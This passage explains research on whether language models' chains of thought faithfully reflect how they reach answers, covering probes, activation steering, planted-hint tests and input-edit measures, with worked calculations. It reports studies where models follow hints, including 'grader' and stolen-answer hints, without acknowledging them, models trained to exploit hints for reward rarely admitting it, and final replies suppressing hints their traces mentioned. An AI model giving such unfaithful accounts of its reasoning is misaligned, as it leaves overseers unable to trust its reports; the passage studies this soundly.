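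If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the chain may have been a false account of how the model reached it. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which answers change as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that unlearning the content is what changed them. Their scores for individual sentences agree only weakly with readers' judgements of which steps matter.

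### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

All these tests infer what happened inside the model from its answers, but researchers can also examine its internal states directly. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the final answer will be "yes". If a probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the model may have a pre-committed answer.

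In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso built probes for five models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used the activation at the last token before the chain of thought, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". With 500 training examples per task, they subtracted the average activation for cases that ended in "no" from the average for cases that ended in "yes". This gives a direction, w, and a new activation scores higher the more it points in that direction.

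Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the average is (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", then w = (2, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. Its value with w is 0.60 for an activation of (2, 1) and −0.14 for (1, 3), so the probe rates the first case as more likely to end in "yes".

The researchers report each probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and tested two changes to the chain. In one test they replaced the chain with "...", and in the other they used GPT-5 to make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the chain implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges in the table cover the five models, and the last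 column shows the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned first.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading chain | Accuracy change from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% | +1.2 points |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% | −0.2 points |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% | +9.4 points |
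| Logical Deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% | +9.7 points |

In Anachronisms, the models judge whether a sentence puts something in the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, they judge whether an action is acceptable, and in Sports Understanding, whether a statement about sport is plausible. In Logical Deduction, they work out the order of several objects from clues.

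The probes' AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out these answers while writing the chain of thought. But reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where the probes did much better, so the benefit of reasoning explains only part of the difference in AUC between tasks.

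A high AUC doesn't prove that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote its reasoning. The activation contains information about the question, so the probe could pick up a clue that the model later uses in its reasoning. Similarly, an experienced doctor might predict most of the model's heart disease answers from the records alone, but that wouldn't show that the answers were already fixed.

Finding information inside a model also does not show how much the answer depends on it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features to compare the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. High overlap was barely related to a large fall.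 Cases with above-median overlap had a large fall 54% of the time, compared with 50% for all cases.

### Removing a chain and contradicting it

Removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers on Anachronisms for all five models. These results are compatible because the two changes test different things.

Removing the chain leaves the question in place and adds nothing that contradicts the model's initial answer. If this has little effect, the model could reach the answer without the text. A misleading chain adds an argument for the opposite answer, and the model can abandon its initial answer even if it had one before it started reasoning. How easily it does so varies, since misleading chains changed far fewer answers on Social Chemistry, where the probes were equally good.

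The results for Logical Deduction are harder to explain. The probes were weak, which suggests that the answer didn't exist yet, but removing the chain changed few answers. Part of the reason may be that the worked examples in the prompt kept their chains when the model's own chain was removed. One model, Qwen 2.5 3B, got 83.2% right with reasoning and 72.4% in a separate test without any chains, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on reasoning. Yet removal changed none of the 50. The model may have learned how to solve the puzzles from the examples. It may also have worked out the answer only when it had to give one, after the point where the probe was applied.

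A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the model may not have used it as a reader would. It may copy the conclusion from the last sentence and ignore the earlier steps, much as Lin and colleagues' driving model followed reversed directions. In the television example, the altered chain arrived at 6%, and the model chose 4.67% although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The mistake affected the answer, but a reader who followed the arithmetic wouldn't have predicted that choice.

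### Steering the model towards another answer

A probe shows only that an activation predicts the answer. To test whether the direction it found can affect the answer, researchers use activation steering, which means adding that direction to the model's activations as it runs:

new activation = old activation + α × w

The size of α sets how strong the push is, and its sign sets whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". In the two-number example, steering (1, 3) with α = 2 gives (5, 1), which raises the score from −0.14 to 0.79.

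Cox and colleagues steered all five models along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. The probe's direction changed more answers on every task. The share of answers changed by random pushes levelled off at about half, which is what guessing between two options would produce. The gap was widest in the two largest models, where random pushes changed fewer answers.

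Steering also changed the reasoning. Without it, one model correctly judged it implausible that the footballer Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the statement plausible. The judgment follows from that false claim. In another case, the question said that Mel finished above Ada, and the steered model reversed this to argue that Ada had finished first. A doctor might catch a false claim about a footballer but would find an invented medical fact harder to spot.

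Many steered chains were much less orderly. A second model, GPT-5-mini, labeled each chain by whether it contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as having a false premise and a conclusion that followed, and 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that didn't. It labeled another 108 as having both faults, and some of these were close to nonsense. When it judged the same chains again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

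Cox and colleagues also applied the push at every token after the prompt, including the answer. It may therefore have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. They accept this and claim only that the direction is relevant to the answer and exists before the chain of thought begins.

### Models trained to reason

The five models are small, belong to the older Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and were not specifically trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker than in the other models except on Anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had almost no effect, even on Anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models rely more on their written reasoning to decide on an answer.

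Other reasoning models have been easier to steer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine). On two sets of requests, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the models wrote any reasoning. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning trace more than 80% of the time. Predictions got noticeably worse early in the trace and then recovered, possibly because the models reconsidered before usually returning to their first choice.

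At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and which way the model was steered. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one test, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. When it was steered towards using a tool, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

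Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first than when it didn't. Written reasoning evidently didn't protect the decision from steering, though a longer reply also gives steering more tokens to act on. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needs a different steering method. The failure to steer that model in the earlier experiment may therefore reflect its design more than its training to reason. Early signals of a decision also appear outside tool calls. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could predict from activations before the reasoning whether models would follow a planted hint.

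The difficulty of the question seems to matter a great deal. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They tracked the answer through each trace in three ways: they used a probe to predict it from the activations so far, stopped the trace and made the model answer at once, and had another language model report whether the partial trace had reached an answer. Linear probes performed close to chance, so they used a more complex probe that combines information from many tokens. Such a probe might work out part of the answer itself, so the forced answers are a useful check.

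On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader model's, where 0 means that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind its internal answers even on the hard questions.

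Much of the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote on easy questions added little. On MMLU, the researchers could stop the model once the probe was 95% confident, use the probe's answer, and keep 97% of the model's accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe was over 90% confident in the final answer from the first step.

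A probe's prediction can still change after it reaches high confidence. In a question about Python 3 code, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that was right only for Python 2. Later in the trace, the model identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer. An experimenter looking only at the earlier activations could have wrongly concluded that the model had committed to the first answer.

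Boppana and colleagues counted steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up about 2.0% of steps in MMLU traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. A "wait" in a trace therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the answer was still open, but models also write it when their answer never wavers.

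## Testing whether explanations mention a planted hint

Probes and steering need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. An experimenter who can only send questions and read replies can instead add something to the question that influences the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. This is usually a planted hint, a cue that makes the model more likely to give an answer the experimenter has chosen.

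### How the test works

Suppose the model answers "no heart disease" for the younger man. The experimenter runs the man's record again with one extra line saying that a senior cardiologist believes he has the disease. The model now answers "yes", and its chain of thought discusses the flat ST segment. Only the extra line differed between the two runs, so it probably changed the answer. The experimenter can then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cardiologist's opinion.

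The experimenter repeats this over many questions, keeps the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and calculates

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If the model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 120 of those explanations, the rate is 40%. Most papers call this a faithfulness rate, although it measures only whether explanations acknowledge one known cause of each answer.

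The formula excludes the other 700 questions. On some of them, the model may have mentioned the hint and rejected it, which a reader would welcome. On others, the hint may have lowered the model's confidence in its first answer without changing it, or raised its confidence in an answer it already favoured. An explanation that left out the hint in those cases would also be incomplete, but the test doesn't count those omissions.

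Some of the 300 switches may also be due to chance. If the model's answers vary between runs, a few will change to the hinted option without the hint's influence, so there is no influence for their explanations to mention. An experimenter can estimate the number of chance switches by counting switches to wrong options that the hint did not name.

### The first results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. The models wrote chains of thought that argued for the hinted option without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

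In a follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested nine such biases on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt contained the bias than when it didn't. The difference was 23 percentage points when a user suggested the answer, and 52 points when a black square marked the correct answers in the worked examples and a wrong answer in the real question.

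The researchers read 1,040 biased answers by hand, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and two retrained versions of it. The original model mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of cases, and an argument planted in the prompt in another 4%. It never mentioned the other biases they checked. One question was about how oil spills affect plants. Without a hint, the model wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available. With a hint towards another option, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect it.

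In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement modestly before the gains levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

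### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were pieces of text, and these changed the answer in about a third of runs (10,276). Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

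| Hint | What the added text claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A formatting tag lists this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
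| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, far above the two rates from 2025. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, up from 39% in the earlier experiment. Young gives three possible reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The comparison therefore can't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

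The models acknowledged stolen answers and grading keys more often than a professor's opinion or their own earlier answer. Young suspects that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, and that admitting deference conflicts with their training to reason independently. The wording of the hints may also explain part of the gap. The "unethical" hint explicitly told the model to use the information, and a model that follows an instruction has more reason to mention it.

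The figures above are all for reasoning traces, which a doctor will probably never see. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, the traces mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the final replies about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a final reply may be too short to give reasons. Either way, the doctor wouldn't learn about the cardiologist's note from the reply.

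### Mentioning a hint and treating it as a reason

The formula's result depends on how a study decides whether a trace "acknowledges" the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces. Software that searched for set phrases, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. When a panel of three language models also judged the traces that the software had not counted, the total rose to 82.6%. The third method, classification by Claude Sonnet 4, gave the 69.7% reported above.

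The overall figure of 74.4% for the phrase search is doubtful, because weighting Young's rates for each hint by the number of cases gives 81.9%. The other two overall figures match their breakdowns.

Disagreement was greatest over the professor's opinion. These are the verdicts on the 2,034 switched answers:

| | Sonnet 4: acknowledged | Sonnet 4: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Search and panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
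| Search and panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the traces. But two methods that say "acknowledged" often will agree often by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The search and panel accepted 97.2% of the traces and Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%, so pₑ = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537. That makes κ about 0.06, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the grader hint, κ was 0.42.

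Almost all the disputed traces mention the professor. In an example Young gives, the model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis of the chemistry it also arrives at B. The phrase search accepts this trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet 4 rejects it because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor's agreement as a coincidence.

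Young considers both readings defensible, but they are useful for different purposes. A mention is enough for a doctor to learn that the model saw a cardiologist's opinion and run the record again without it, even if the model claims to have reached the same view alone. That claim is probably false as an account of why the model answered "yes", since the model had answered "no" before it saw the opinion. The stricter count is closer to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

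Sonnet 4 was not always the stricter judge. On the metadata hint, it accepted 69.9% of traces, while the search and panel accepted 60.4%. In one trace, the model wrote that D was most consistent with the "expected format". Sonnet 4 took this as a reference to the hidden answer tag, but the model may not have meant that. No humans labelled the traces, so nobody knows which method makes fewer mistakes.

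The choice of method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These changes contradict the description in *Lie to Me* of the relative rankings as stable across the two methods. Rankings at the top and bottom of the list change less than those in the middle.

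### Asking the model what it noticed

A model might leave a hint out of its explanation because the hint played no part in its processing, or because the model doesn't report everything that did. In December 2025, Mehta (2026, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*) gave 11 models MMLU questions that contained either a tag marking a wrong option as verified or the opinion of a user who was "usually correct". To try to tell the two explanations apart, Mehta then asked the models in a second message whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them.

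With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked whether they had noticed it, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. When warned that someone was monitoring their reasoning, they mentioned the hint without being asked in 21.8% of trials, and the difference from 20.7% could easily be chance.

The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it can't be compared with the rates above. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained what GDP is, correctly chose "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. Its explanation may still have included everything that affected its answer. Across all the main trials, the models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those (70%). But about a third of the trials included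 an instruction to report hints, so the 70% doesn't show how often models mention hints without being told to.

The follow-up question can't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. The hint was still in the conversation when the model read the question, so the model could find it there and say "yes" whether or not it had affected the earlier answer. Mehta also acknowledges that the question is leading and encourages a "yes". In addition, the records list 317 answers in which a model followed the hint, didn't mention it and then denied noticing it, but the reported rates of admission allow for only about 33 denials.

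Mehta instructed models to check each question for hints, suggested answers or tags before answering, and every reply in the main experiment then counted as acknowledging the hint. But when the questions contained no hint, the same instruction led the models to apparently report a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). In a separate experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that matched the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Asking a model to look for hints may therefore make it more likely to follow them.

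Some of the false reports may come from the scoring. Mehta's software counted a reply as reporting a hint if it contained any word from a list that included "hint", "notice" and "observe", so it could count a reply stating that the question contained no hints. Mehta did not check the software against human readers, and the true rate of false reports could be well below 68.2%. The perfect score under the instruction could be too high for the same reason.

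### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

All these experiments treat an unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, whose title refers to a 2025 paper in which Barez and colleagues warn against relying on chains of thought alone. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected an answer, because the computation is spread across the whole network. An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still describe other parts of the process correctly.

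Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Three small models switched to answers suggested by a professor, a metadata tag or black squares, and their chains of thought did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied the tests from the previous section to those chains. Replacing the chain with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. Where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, they made it unlearn the chain's sentences one at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer for at least half of those chains on every task and with every hint.

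Many chains that omit the hint therefore still affect the answer. The tests measure different things, so a chain can pass one and fail another. For example, a model could write a medical argument for "yes" because that was the answer in the cardiologist's note, and then rely on the argument when it answers. Removing the argument would change the answer, but a reader of the argument would not know that the note had prompted it.

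### Sampling more explanations

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They drew 128 chains for each question and kept the ones that ended in the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k chains drawn from these mentions the hint. If n chains reached the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, then for one question

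faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 10 of the chains for the younger man end in "yes" and 2 of those mention the cardiologist. Then faithful@1 is 0.20, and faithful@4 is 1 − C(8, 4) / C(10, 4) = 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67.

With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata tag and the black squares, extra chains made almost no difference for any of the three models. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three hints.

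Zaman and Srivastava think the score rises with k, the number of chains sampled, because the explanations are incomplete. In their view, the hint influences every chain, but the model mentions it in only some of them. They reject the alternative, that the model is only occasionally faithful and sampling more chains makes it likelier to find a faithful one. One of their reasons is that the score climbs steadily, but it would do so under either interpretation. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its chains, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

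They also argue that if mentions were random, the curves would be similar for all the hints. But a model that almost never mentions the metadata tag would have a nearly flat curve for that reason alone. The measure does show that some models can name the professor as an influence but usually don't, which is useful to someone training them to do it more often. A doctor normally reads one explanation, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for her.

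The researchers suggest that tight length limits cause much of the omission. Their measure doesn't test this directly, because it samples more chains rather than longer ones. Chen and colleagues' result is evidence against this explanation, since their models had room to write and the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Mention detection was unreliable here too. The language model that searched the chains for the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the removal and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions. That check does not cover faithful@k, which depends on the same detector.

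### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

Stronger evidence for their position comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. It can act directly, because the model still sees it when it answers. It can also act through the chain, by changing what the model writes. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the chain written without the hint, and cₕ the chain written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

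direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Invented numbers for the younger man illustrate the calculation. With no note and the original chain, the probability of "yes" is 0.10. Adding the note but keeping the original chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the note but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. Most of the note's influence would then pass through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentioned a cardiologist.

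Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on every task when the hint was a professor's opinion. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata tag, and usually smaller with the black squares. But Qwen-3-32B's chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was the metadata tag.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's influence through a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. They picked 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model generate 100 continuations, then did the same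 with the first two sentences, and so on.

The more of the chain Macar and colleagues copied into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model did not immediately correct the copied text, although it could no longer see the hint. Across all the chains they collected, the word "wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step.

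They chose questions on which the hint worked and selected the chains by hand, so the results show how an unmentioned hint can act, but not how often it acts this way. Still, the results and the indirect effects together make it hard to maintain that a chain that omits the hint plays no part in producing the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava are right to reject that view.

The results are less reassuring for someone reading the chain. Every sentence about the younger man's ST segment could be true, and the model could have used each one, even though the cardiologist's note determined which findings it discussed. An explanation has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, but a reader would want to know about the hint, because the experimenter chose cases where adding it changed the answer. When the chain omits the hint, the reasons it gives may also have played a part, and an acknowledgement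 rate can't show whether they did.

### When models stop following hints

The test works only on models that follow hints. In Young's experiments, the average share of answers that changed ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, which left hundreds of cases per model. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list of options, changed only 186 answers across all 12 models. With about 16 cases per model, if explanations actually mentioned the hint 50% of the time, the measured rate could easily fall between 25% and 75%. Young left this hint out of the comparison of hint types.

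Chance switches also matter more as the hint's real influence declines. Suppose 2% of answers would switch to the hinted option by chance. If 30% switch in total, chance accounts for one switch in 15. If only 3% switch, chance accounts for two in three, and a model that reported every real influence would still score about 33%.

After training, a model can score worse on acknowledgement even though it gives far fewer answers influenced by a hint it doesn't mention. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer. On new tasks, the effect of a suggestion fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Among the biased answers they checked by hand, the share that mentioned the suggestion fell from 4% to zero.

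For someone choosing a model, the acknowledgement rate is often less useful than the share of all hinted runs in which the answer switched and the explanation didn't acknowledge the hint. The two measures can rank models differently. In Young's data, Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest acknowledgement rate of the 12 models, at 39.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B's is 68.3%. But Qwen3.5-27B followed the hints more than twice as often. By Sonnet 4's verdicts, it switched without acknowledging the hint in about 17% of its runs with text hints, compared with about 15% for Seed-1.6-Flash.

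Stronger hints can make models switch answers more often, but Young suspects that more explicit wording also makes models more likely to mention the hints. If so, the mention rate for strong hints may be a poor guide to how often models mention the faint cues in a real patient's record. Researchers can also test explanations without hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* and, in one comparison of five models, counted between 0.49% and 13.49% of question pairs as unfaithful.

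## Testing explanations by editing the input

A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions a cue that the experimenter has added, but a patient's record normally contains no such cue. The doctor needs to know whether the explanation is right about how the age, the ECG and the cholesterol affected the answer. An experimenter can change one of these details, run the model again, measure how much the answer changes, and compare that with the importance the explanation gives to that detail. If changing the age changes the answer a lot, an explanation that never mentions age is incomplete.

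### Inserting a word

The simplest edit is to add a word. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) searched for words that changed a model's answer when added to the input. They counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the added word.

In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model correctly answered "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

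The researchers chose words in two ways. They put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they trained a second model to suggest words that would change the answer. Each method tried four words in each of four places. The table combines the results of both methods, and the ranges cover four explanation systems built on T5-base.

| Dataset | Questions where an added word changed the answer | Share of those with an omission | Share of all questions with an omission |
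|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CosE (common-sense questions) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (finding the sentence that defies common sense) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column does not give the share of unfaithful explanations, because the researchers had up to 32 chances per question to find an omission and would probably have found more with more attempts. The test also examines explanations of the edited questions. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) point out in *Walk the Talk?* that a model may explain the original question better or worse than the edited one.

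An added word could also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention toward another part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues accept this but think the explanation should still mention the word, because the answer changed when they added it.

The researchers also built new questions from the models' explanations. If the stated reasons were enough for the model's answer, the model should give the same answer when it sees only those reasons. In one case, a model answered "neutral" and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model answered that the first sentence implied the second, contradicting its own explanation. On e-SNLI, the researchers could build such pairs for only 39% to 45% of the questions, and the answer changed in roughly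 a fifth of those. On ComVE, the answer changed for 23% to 40% of all questions.

### Comparing a word's effect with its mention

A model could pass the word-insertion test by copying the whole question as its explanation, since the copy would always contain the added word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore test whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also measure how far the probabilities move, whereas Atanasova and colleagues' test counts a shift from 49% to 51% if it changes the top answer but does not count a shift from 1% to 49%.

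For each edit i, let Iᵢ be its effect on the answer, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the edited detail and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in probability across all possible answers:

I = ½ Σ |p(y | edited input) − p(y | original input)|

The score is the Pearson correlation between effect and mention, where a bar denotes an average over the edits:

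r = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means that whether an explanation mentions a detail gives no information about that detail's effect, and a negative score means that explanations tend to mention the details that matter less.

Suppose the model gives the younger man a 0.20 probability of "yes, heart disease", and an experimenter makes four separate edits to his record. All the numbers are invented. Because the model has only two possible answers, I is the change in the probability of "yes".

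| Edit to the younger man's record | New probability of "yes" | Effect (I) | Mentioned (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age becomes 60 to 70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cholesterol becomes high | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| ST segment becomes normal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Fasting blood sugar becomes high | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 |

The average effect is 0.25 and the average mention is 0.5. The top line of the formula is

(0.35 × −0.5) + (0.05 × 0.5) + (−0.15 × 0.5) + (−0.25 × −0.5) = −0.10

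The squared deviations add up to 0.21 for the effects and 1 for the mentions, so r = −0.10 / √0.21 ≈ −0.22. If the explanation had also mentioned age after the first edit, r would be about 0.63. If it had mentioned age and cholesterol but not the ST segment, r would be about 0.87. An explanation that mentioned all four details would have no score, because r is undefined when the mentions don't vary.

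Siegel and colleagues applied this measure to Llama 2 models by inserting adjectives and adverbs into the input. These results are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. ECQA is another set of common-sense questions. The omission rate is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation left out.

| Dataset | Omission rate, answer first | Correlation, answer first | Omission rate, explanation first | Correlation, explanation first |
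|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 69.2% | 0.238 |

ECQA has the lowest omission rates and the lowest correlations. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most added words whether or not those words had any effect. Explaining first gave higher correlations only on ComVE.

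### How length affects the score

In their later study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation is also biased, in favour of short explanations. Randomly added words rarely change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, so a detailed explanation has many chances to mention a word that had no effect on the answer.

They show this with a simpler version of the score, which records only whether the top answer changed. Let T be the share of answer-changing words that explanations mention, F the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others. The correlation is then

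φ = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

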